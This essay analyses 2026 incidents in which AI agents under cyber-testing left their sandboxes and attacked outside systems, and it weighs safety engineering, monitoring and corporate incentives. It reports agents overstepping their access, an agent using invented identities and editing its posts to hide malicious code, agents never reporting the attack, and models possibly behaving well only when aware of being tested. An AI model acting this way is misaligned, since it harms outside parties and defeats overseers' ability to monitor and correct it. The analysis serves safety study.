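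Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

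AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the test itself, so it learned of the agents' behaviour only after three days. It acknowledges that a maintainer's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented the worst outcome.

The ten runs with unsanctioned actions make up 8% of the total. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). The rate for Mythos 5 is a rough guide because the nine runs were not independent decisions to attack. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

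As at OpenAI, task design contributed to the attacks. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the test. But Mythos 5 also attacked in runs where it had everything it needed to succeed in the intended way, so impossible tasks do not fully explain its behavior.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated versions of the original challenge to test a natural defence of the model, that it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less marked.

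This suggests that the model's talk of simulation was more an excuse than a cause. The replay has an unavoidable weakness, though, because its targets really were simulated, and a model that realized this could attack without believing it was hurting anyone. The original incident does not have this weakness, since the maintainer was a real person on the live internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models could do well in tests and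 still behave like Mythos 5 outside them.

Other cases give a rough idea of how often test agents attack outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The outside firm that built the tests told the models they had no internet connection, but they had been given one by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In most of those transcripts, the agent could not have attacked anyone, so the search does not show that attacks are rare among agents that have the opportunity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's own list has 44 incidents, but these include faked results as well as escapes from test environments.

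### Four readings of the incidents

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety engineering of AI systems, attributes the OpenAI incident to neglect of basic engineering, and some security practitioners agree. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular, who found no sign that OpenAI took "any basic measures" to keep the model isolated. He thinks the company should have physically separated the test from the public internet.

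This description goes too far. OpenAI had used sandboxes and blocked direct internet access, and the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get around those controls. The criticism is much stronger if it concerns the risks OpenAI left in place. OpenAI let agents running hacking tests share an internet-connected service, gave many of them the same credential for it, and resumed testing within three days of an outage its agents had caused.

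The law professor Kate Klonick thinks the incidents are being hyped in a way that misdirects regulators. There is some reason to distrust the vocabulary. OpenAI took words such as "swarm" and "collective" from the agents' own messages, and these words suggest a shared purpose that the agents, which overwrote each other's work, did not have. The operation also failed to improve a single score. But the damage does not depend on how OpenAI described it, since Hugging Face had detected and announced an intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's AI agents were behind it.

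Archer and Suhendra argue in the magazine *Noema* that the incident reveals a limit of the models' generality, not a rebellion. The transcripts support their view that it was not a rebellion, since the agents were trying to pass a test and seldom wrote about escaping human oversight. The agents' misunderstanding of the scoring program fits the claim about generality. They could find unknown flaws in commercial software, but they never submitted the flags they had to see whether they would pass, at least in any case that changed the group's conclusion. This reading offers little reassurance about safety, because the threshold view requires only that an agent treat safeguards as obstacles, not that it be hostile, and Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whatever the agents' motives.

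Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, consider it a major warning shot, meaning a limited incident that reveals a danger before it causes severe harm. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The incident meets the definition if more capable agents would act similarly with worse results, and there is suggestive evidence that they would. Chain-of-thought reviews showed that severe forms of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment both became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded such behaviour in some cases, so it might be able to train the behaviour away.

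These readings conflict less than their tone suggests. A company can neglect basic precautions and thereby reveal a real danger, and the agents that reveal it can be both narrow-minded and free of any wish to rebel. Three disagreements are about facts:

- How much isolation OpenAI had in place, which its technical report largely answers.
- Whether its normal safeguards would have stopped the attack, for which the only tests are OpenAI's own.
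- How much the agents achieved by working together, which the investigators could not measure.

The remaining differences are in emphasis. Khlaaf focuses on the company's choices, while Cotra and Alexander focus on the agents' abilities. Klonick worries about what regulators will neglect if they concentrate on incidents like this one, a concern that transcripts from OpenAI can't resolve.

### Whether a known precaution makes the risk ordinary

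Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that known control methods would have prevented this attack. That supports the means claim, that known methods can control the risks of agentic AI. It is much weaker evidence for the kind claim, that these risks are ordinary ones. The same precaution can work against different kinds of risk, as a closed gate stops both a straying cow and a thief.

The test is also too easy to pass in hindsight, because after almost any accident, even one that was entirely new at the time, an investigator can name something that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether competent engineers would have chosen the precaution beforehand. The OpenAI incident passes this test fairly well, because the company already used chain-of-thought monitoring elsewhere. The AISI incident does too, because the institute already had detailed controls on internet access in all its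 other evaluations.

A precaution that stops one agent may not stop the next. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about and rebuilt the service. The first agents in the investigators' dataset started at about 21:00 on July 7, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging unauthorised messages again. The Slammer worm, by contrast, could not infect a machine once the flaw it used was closed.

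That is the best evidence in either incident for the threshold view, but OpenAI had repaired only particular holes in a service that still connected the agents to the outside world. After July 20 it removed the service from the test environment, and nothing in the incident shows that agents of this ability could have got around its removal.

The number of agents that joined in is the hardest fact to square with the claim that agentic AI risks are the same in kind as ordinary technology risks. The agents could be compared to employees who, given an impossible target, break into another firm's offices to find out how their bonuses are calculated. Companies have seen cheating and burglary before, but it is hard to imagine 533 employees learning of the plan, more than nine in ten of them joining within hours, and none of the others telling a manager. People differ in temperament and in what they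 fear, and organisations rely on those differences more than they usually notice. Nearly all of these agents, however, were instances of one model. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike update, although the fault here was a shared readiness to join an attack.

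## Whether existing safety engineering can contain agents

If nearly every copy of a model will join an attack, a company cannot count on some copies to restrain the others, so it needs safeguards outside the model. According to the means claim, engineers already know how to build such safeguards. Most of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor list in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay come from system safety, which deals with accidents, and computer security, which deals with intruders. Each method works only under certain conditions, which agents do not always meet.

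### Five safeguards and their conditions

| Safeguard | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives a program only the access its task requires | The owner knows what the task requires, and the program cannot get more |
| Fail-safe | Puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state | Something detects the malfunction, and a safe state exists |
| Circuit breaker | Stops a system when some measurement passes a limit | The measurement changes before the harm happens |
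| Reversible actions | Let people undo what the system did | People can restore everything the system damaged |
| Defence in depth | Puts several layers between a fault and an accident | The layers do not all fail together |

Least privilege is easy to apply to a program with a fixed job. A payroll program needs the payroll records and little else. But people give agents open-ended jobs, and someone who asks an agent to repair a website may not know which files and services the repair will involve. The user can start the agent with very little access and approve each addition, but doing so uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Users therefore have a reason to grant too much access at the start.

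A fail-safe works only if the state it leaves a system in is safe. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled a reactor. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. Just after a catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the flow low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air. Stopping an agent can go wrong in the same way. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another, neither system may be usable.

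Circuit breakers suit financial markets because prices are easy to measure. A company can also measure how much an agent spends, how many commands it runs and how much data leaves its machine. Unusual outgoing data alerted AISI's security team in July. However, the PocketOS agent deleted a live database with a single command, so a limit on the number of commands would not have stopped it.

Making actions reversible protects against destruction better than against disclosure. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it cannot make outsiders forget private data that an agent has published. A copy of an agent on someone else's machine is also hard to remove.

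### How much extra layers help

Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers, such as a permission check, an automatic reviewer and a network filter, and each layer misses 10% of harmful actions. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause that defeats all three layers together. The shared cause then lets through 1% of harmful actions, and each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own. The chance of getting past all three is about

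0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0107

or 1 in 93. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps.

An agent may also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the table uses 700 attempts:

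| Layers | Share of misses with one cause | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 4 | None | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 3 | A tenth | 1 in 93 | 99.9% |
| 4 | A tenth | 1 in 99 | 99.9% |
| 3 | A twentieth | 1 in 171 | 98% |

These figures illustrate the method and do not estimate the risk in that incident, where the attempts were far from independent. If 700 copies of a model all try the same thing, the risk is little higher than if one copy tries it. If the copies tell each other what failed, as OpenAI's agents did, they can choose each attempt better than the last, and the risk may be higher than the table shows.

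Shared causes of failure are easy to find in practice. The agent and its automatic reviewer may use the same model, or a management decision may remove several layers together, as when OpenAI planned its test without hacking filters, automatic review of risky actions or chain-of-thought monitoring. Defence in depth for agents therefore benefits more from using different kinds of layers, and putting different people in charge of them, than from adding more layers of the same kind.

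### Opponents that adapt

An agent that looks for ways around safeguards does not have a fixed failure rate, and it can also break the conditions that the other methods depend on. It may find credentials that give it more access than its owner intended, or learn a circuit breaker's limit and stay below it. Making actions reversible is more reliable against such an agent, because a backup works whatever the agent did, as long as the agent cannot reach it. PocketOS, for example, recovered using backups that its agent could not reach.

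Computer security engineers already plan for human attackers who adapt. They ask what an attacker with certain skills, time and money could do, then try to close every route open to that attacker. This approach transfers to agents quite well, but some of its assumptions about attackers do not. A human intruder gets tired and fears prison, and few criminal groups could assign hundreds of skilled people to one target for days, whereas running another copy of an agent takes only computing time.

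After its own incident, AISI relied on familiar security measures like these. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI was able to resume most of its testing by October 1. This is good evidence that known methods can be adapted to agents within about two months, but it is too early to know how well the new controls will work against agents more capable than Mythos 5.

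Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said the attack on Hugging Face had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies that OpenAI's monitor was not running, so the incident could not have shown that monitoring fails. He is right about monitoring, but OpenAI's failure to run the monitor counts against the uptake claim. Shoshany has a better case on containment, because OpenAI did use sandboxes and its agents got out of them. Still, one set of sandboxes connected to a shared service is a weak test of containment in general.

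### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a broader way to analyze such accidents. Engineers traditionally describe an accident as a chain of events and look for a link they could have broken, often a failed part. No part failed in the English reactor. The computer followed its instructions, and the accident came from how those instructions interacted with the state of the plant. Leveson writes that most accidents involving software happen this way.

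In Nancy Leveson's STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a property of the whole system and not of any single part. Legislators and regulators set limits for companies, managers set limits for staff, and staff set limits for machines. People at each level need feedback from the level below to know whether their limits are working. An accident happens when these controls do not keep the system within safe limits.

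Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows the difference. An investigator could trace the leak to a worker who left out a metal disk while washing pipes. But the company had already stopped refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff to save money, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. She concludes that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have caused an accident. Bhopal also shows why layers of protection seldom fail independently, since pressure to cut costs can weaken all of them over the same few years.

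STAMP has a companion method for finding dangers in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) teaches. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. Examine how each control action could become unsafe. People may fail to take it when it is necessary, take it when it is not, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
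4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

Stopping the test was one of the control actions at OpenAI. On June 27 staff had the feedback they needed, because an alert had led them to the right test, but they advised that it could continue. In STPA terms, they failed to take a necessary control action, perhaps because they did not realise what the agents were becoming able to do. A chain-of-events account that began with the flaw in the shared service would omit this decision. The analysis also suggests that, besides fixing the flaw, OpenAI had to change who could stop a test and on what evidence, which it later did.

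Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI more systematically. They start with a simple loop in which a person sends commands to a system containing an AI and receives feedback from it, then list ways control could fail at each part of the loop. Regulators in other industries would recognise some of these failures, such as an organisation depending on a system too heavily to switch it off, or relaxing its rules after a lucky period without accidents. Other failures require an AI with goals of its own, which might behave well only during testing, falsify the feedback, or refuse a shutdown command by making the person who sent it appear to be an imposter.

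Barrett and colleagues think the method can cover such cases because people are also hard to see into and sometimes deceive their superiors, and analysts have already used STPA on organisations. In these, one chief executive controls thousands of employees who are collectively far more capable. But Barrett and colleagues also note that the speed of AI systems and how widely they can deceive may make them different in kind from people. Copies of one model also lack employees' differences in temperament and loyalty.

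The study is a modest test of the means claim. It demonstrates the method on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of the listed scenarios applied. But it does not cover interactions among several AI systems, which were central to the attack on Hugging Face, and it leaves open whether the method can be used on superintelligence. A method can also identify a hazard without providing a way to contain it. Barrett and colleagues note that an analysis might show designers that they could not control a planned system and should not build it. The analysis would then have succeeded, but the means claim would be false for that system.

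*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former AISI risk modeller that takes its title from one of Leveson's books, argues that agents are unusual in this framework because a capable agent can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. It could, for example, tamper with the logs its operators read or spread propaganda that influences the politicians who regulate its developer. If agents take over much of the research at AI companies, fewer people will be able to notice and report problems.

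Companies have always influenced their regulators by lobbying them and controlling what they see, so the lower levels of Leveson's hierarchy have never simply obeyed the higher ones. Unlike the English reactor, which could overheat but could not persuade anyone that its temperature was normal, an agent at the bottom of the hierarchy can also influence the levels above it.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

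Leveson expects better design and management to prevent accidents. Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, was less hopeful. He argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident however well people run them. The parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly, with little slack in which to stop it.

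More safeguards do not solve this problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Leveson gives the example of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its computer control system. In flight tests, all the software problems came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. The CrowdStrike crash had a similar cause: a product installed to protect millions of computers stopped them from working.

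Perrow also doubted that one organisation could meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means the people closest to a problem need freedom to work out what is happening, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so everyone has to follow central procedures.

The reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who in the 1980s began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book about this research, describes them as complex operations that worked under time pressure and "in the best cases were nearly error free". These organisations used different lines of authority in normal, busy and emergency conditions. A crew can therefore follow strict procedure on an ordinary day and let the person nearest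 the danger decide in a crisis. Perrow thought an organisation could hardly manage both.

AI companies could copy some of this, for instance by letting any engineer stop a test. The rest would be harder to copy. Carrier crews practise constantly on equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few months. High-reliability organisations also rely on junior people to report trouble, but none of the agents that saw the attack on Hugging Face reported it to a human.

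*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both schools leave key concepts ambiguous and confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its designers specified, as the computer at the English chemical plant did. An organisation can also carry out a dangerous plan without making an error. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings about high-reliability organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

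Air traffic control also owes much of its safety record to its design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. This makes the system less tightly coupled, so its safety partly supports Perrow's advice to redesign dangerous systems. But his theory predicts only that accidents will happen, not how often, and an accident every thousand years would matter much less than one every month.

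For agents, the most useful idea in this debate is that engineers can remove connections as well as add safeguards. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent works this way by adding slack to a process that had none. OpenAI did the same when it took the shared service out of its test environment. But companies want agents because they work fast and can reach many systems, so making an agent slower or less connected makes it less valuable. That gives companies a reason to prefer another filter, even where Perrow's theory suggests it will help less.

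### An ordinary accident that nobody could manage quickly

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) almost fully accepts the kind claim but doubts the means claim. The foundation, an American think tank, compares the attack on Hugging Face to the Morris worm and regards both as the sort of accident that complex technology inevitably produces. It thinks society should expect such incidents and even welcome them, since people learn from failure. Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that cause unavoidable accidents, but the foundation replies that society may decide an occasional accident is better than starting again.

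The foundation's account of the history is less reassuring than its conclusion. The emergency response team set up after the Morris worm began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent team. The foundation draws on research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke to explain that the main difficulty was trust. A few administrators who knew each other had stopped the Morris worm, but a global network required strangers to share sensitive information. It took about 15 years to develop the standards, handbooks and personal ties that made this possible. The foundation writes that people have far less time than that to prepare for malicious groups of agents.

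By this account, self-copying programs were a familiar and well-understood danger for most of the time that institutions struggled to manage them, so an ordinary danger can still develop faster than institutions respond to it. But the internet survived those years with piecemeal defences, which suggests that a slow response can be good enough when each accident does limited damage. The foundation's advice to learn from failure depends on accidents being limited in this way.

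The foundation exaggerates one part of the parallel. It writes that the truth about the attack on Hugging Face emerged weeks later in a conference talk, but about a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out, OpenAI identified them as its own and told Hugging Face. The underlying worry is still sound, because Hugging Face learned who had attacked it from the agents' owner, and a criminal owner would have kept quiet.

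### Monitoring as the weak point

Fail-safes, circuit breakers and Leveson's control loops all need some way of detecting that an agent is doing something wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. It also makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Without monitoring, an agent facing three independent layers has a 50% chance of getting past them in 700 attempts. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading someone to shut the agent down permanently, the agent's chance of success falls to about 9%. If only 0.1% of failed attempts lead to a shutdown, its chance of success is about 38%.

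*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from AISI's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This weakens the means claim because engineers usually expect a safeguard to keep working until it wears out or someone changes it, but a monitor can become less effective when the company installs a newer model. A successful test of the monitor on last year's agent would then be weak evidence that it works on this year's.

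In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It found that improvements in the first stage of training tend to increase how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. It also claims that its monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true of the models involved, it may not be true of their successors.

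A monitor can examine an agent's commands and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. Developers can also, in principle, look inside their own models, but nobody seems to have done that in the OpenAI case. Henry searched the company's report and the outside investigators' report and found no mention of it. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents working through long tasks.

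Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, observes that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. Containment can make up for some of that shortfall, because blocking an agent's internet access works whether or not anybody understands its reasoning. But a company that can see less of what its agents are doing has to take away more of their access, which makes them less useful.

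## Whether companies and governments will apply the safeguards

A company that monitors its agents closely and limits their access gives up some of the speed and convenience it wanted from them. According to the uptake claim, companies will accept this loss because they will lose more by being careless. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to apply safeguards mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They wanted safety regulation wherever market forces were not enough.

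### Why safety might pay

Narayanan and Kapoor start from industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Customers and workers could not judge how safe products and workplaces were, and companies left others to bear most of the cost of accidents. This competition ended once regulation made companies bear that cost. Regulators can set standards and inspect companies, make them liable for harm, or require labels and certificates so that buyers can judge safety.

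Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and it was about to shut down when they wrote the essay. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Critics accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and it was facing lawsuits whose effect on the company was still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

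Four companies are a small sample, and regulation played a larger part in the example than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They call its role "small but helpful", yet they attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, which was a regulator's decision. Companies that test AI agents in the United States hold no comparable licence that a regulator could revoke.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, social media. Platforms use AI to choose what people see, and have arguably paid too little attention to safety. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on AI recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds have caused. People have also had more than a century to develop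 expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of the car, few thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

Agents have something in common with both. The damage at PocketOS was obvious by Saturday morning, but its founder and the hosting company still disagreed about who had made it possible. Hugging Face found the intruders in its systems within days but didn't learn whose they were until OpenAI told it.

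### What a careless company stands to lose

Some arithmetic shows why it matters whether victims can trace the harm. Suppose a company considers only money. It will adopt a safeguard if

cost of the safeguard < *d* × *H* × *s*

where *d* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm an accident would do, and *s* is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for, whether in damages, fines or lost customers.

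Say a monitoring system costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. Whether the company buys it depends on *s*:

| Share of the harm the company expects to pay | Expected saving to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | Buys the system |
| 50% | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 20% | $0.4 million | Does without |

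In the self-driving example *s* was fairly high, and for social media it has been low. Time pressure can also deter a company from installing safeguards. If installing the system delays a product by a week, and that week is worth $5 million in sales, the company will skip it even if it expects to pay for all of the harm. Much of that $5 million may go to a competitor, so the delay costs the company far more than it costs society. Competition can therefore lead a company to skip a sensible precaution.

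The incentive is also weaker for very large accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident does ten times as much harm as the company is worth, *s* is at most 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the eventual failure of a careless company is little consolation if the company is big enough to take civilisation down with it.

### Warnings from staff

In September 2026 The New York Times described such a decision at OpenAI. According to the article, which also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on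 time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

An ignored warning is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people in any large company warn about many things, and after an accident reporters find the warnings that came true. But in this case the executives reportedly cited the release schedule rather than saying the employees were mistaken. The safeguard was also easy to apply by industry standards, since OpenAI already monitored many of its other training runs.

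According to the same article, outside security researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, acts on reported flaws immediately, and has slowed some of its AI research, but recognises that it must improve faster. According to 杨, OpenAI also paused the release of a model called GPT-6.1.

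OpenAI has reported the most incidents of concern, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, blames OpenAI for poor security and careless training but does not think its competitors are much better.

OpenAI did more on November 2, when it announced a "security sprint" that would bring in outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). A day later, Reuters reported that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The sprint fits the pattern of companies correcting themselves after an accident, which is useful but isn't enough to support the claim that they will apply safeguards in time.

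Safety staff can only warn executives if they feel free to speak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The letter gives one side of the dispute and can't settle whether the dismissals were justified. But its point about fear could hold either way, since employees who don't know why colleagues lost their jobs may well keep quiet.

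### Models that companies hold back

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

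The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than colleagues who don't talk to reporters. If the sources are right, the report counts against the means claim as well, because it describes systems that the people with the best tools cannot yet control. Its evidence on the uptake claim is mixed. Both companies had much stronger models than the ones they were selling, so commercial pressure had not made them release everything. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, an expensive precaution that no law required.

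Withholding a model from release does not address the danger seen in the July incidents, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Whether European law covers tests

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over these companies. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month because agents from both companies had left test environments and hacked other systems.

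It isn't clear that the Act applies. It exempts research, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe doesn't regulate a model until it is on the market. Legislators had reasons to exempt research, since most of it harms nobody and heavy rules would discourage it, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders even if its developer calls the work research.

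A finding against the companies would be the best evidence so far that governments will enforce safeguards for agents. A fine of 3% of turnover would also raise *s* even when victims cannot prove their losses. But the investigations would start about five months after the attack and could take much longer to finish, by which time the companies will have replaced the models involved.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed in September 2026

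In September, Kapoor and Narayanan published more than 13,000 words on the incidents, which they describe as their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They wanted to find a middle position between security practitioners and AI safety researchers. Most of the practitioners thought companies had failed to take basic precautions, while most of the researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning.

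Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that the incidents are primarily a security problem. This fits their preference for defending against specific harms, among which they name cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risks of military AI. They also think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear in law.

However, they write that security for AI agents is "not a solved problem", and they ask for investment in three areas:

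- Research into better ways of controlling agents as they become more capable.
- Work to turn existing research and known techniques into tools that companies can use.
- Organisational changes that make sure companies actually use them.

Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they hope would end the habit of moving fast and breaking things. The standards are aimed at the problem of companies failing to apply safeguards, as when OpenAI had a monitor in July but left it off. Kapoor and Narayanan describe such standards as a way to "pace the frontier", a slogan from the other side of the debate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used it to call for slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up.

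Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they neglected risks that arise during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They say they made the last mistake because they gave too little weight to "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others.

They present these three admissions as updates to a framework that has otherwise held up. That is fair for the claim that agentic AI poses the same kinds of risk as ordinary technology, which none of the admissions undermines. For example, an agent that breaks into a company during a badly supervised test can still be a familiar kind of danger.

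The neglect of development and evaluation is more serious than it sounds, because the original essay also offered no mechanism that would make companies careful at that stage. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and they worried much less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it. Nearly everything they expected to keep companies careful also applies at deployment. Customers abandon an unreliable product, regulators revoke a licence, and managers give a system more responsibility only after it does well. An internal test has no customers and usually needs no licence, and companies may give a new model dangerous tools on the first day of testing.

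The admission about precautions means giving up part of the ordinary-risk view. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that market forces, with some help from regulators, would bring controls into use. By September 2026 they were recommending changes to make this happen. The recommendation may be good, but it cannot reassure anyone as the prediction did. A reader who gave each of the three claims a probability of 0.8 would have put the chance that all were true at about 0.51. If that reader now lowers only the claim that controls will be used, to 0.5, the chance falls to 0.32.

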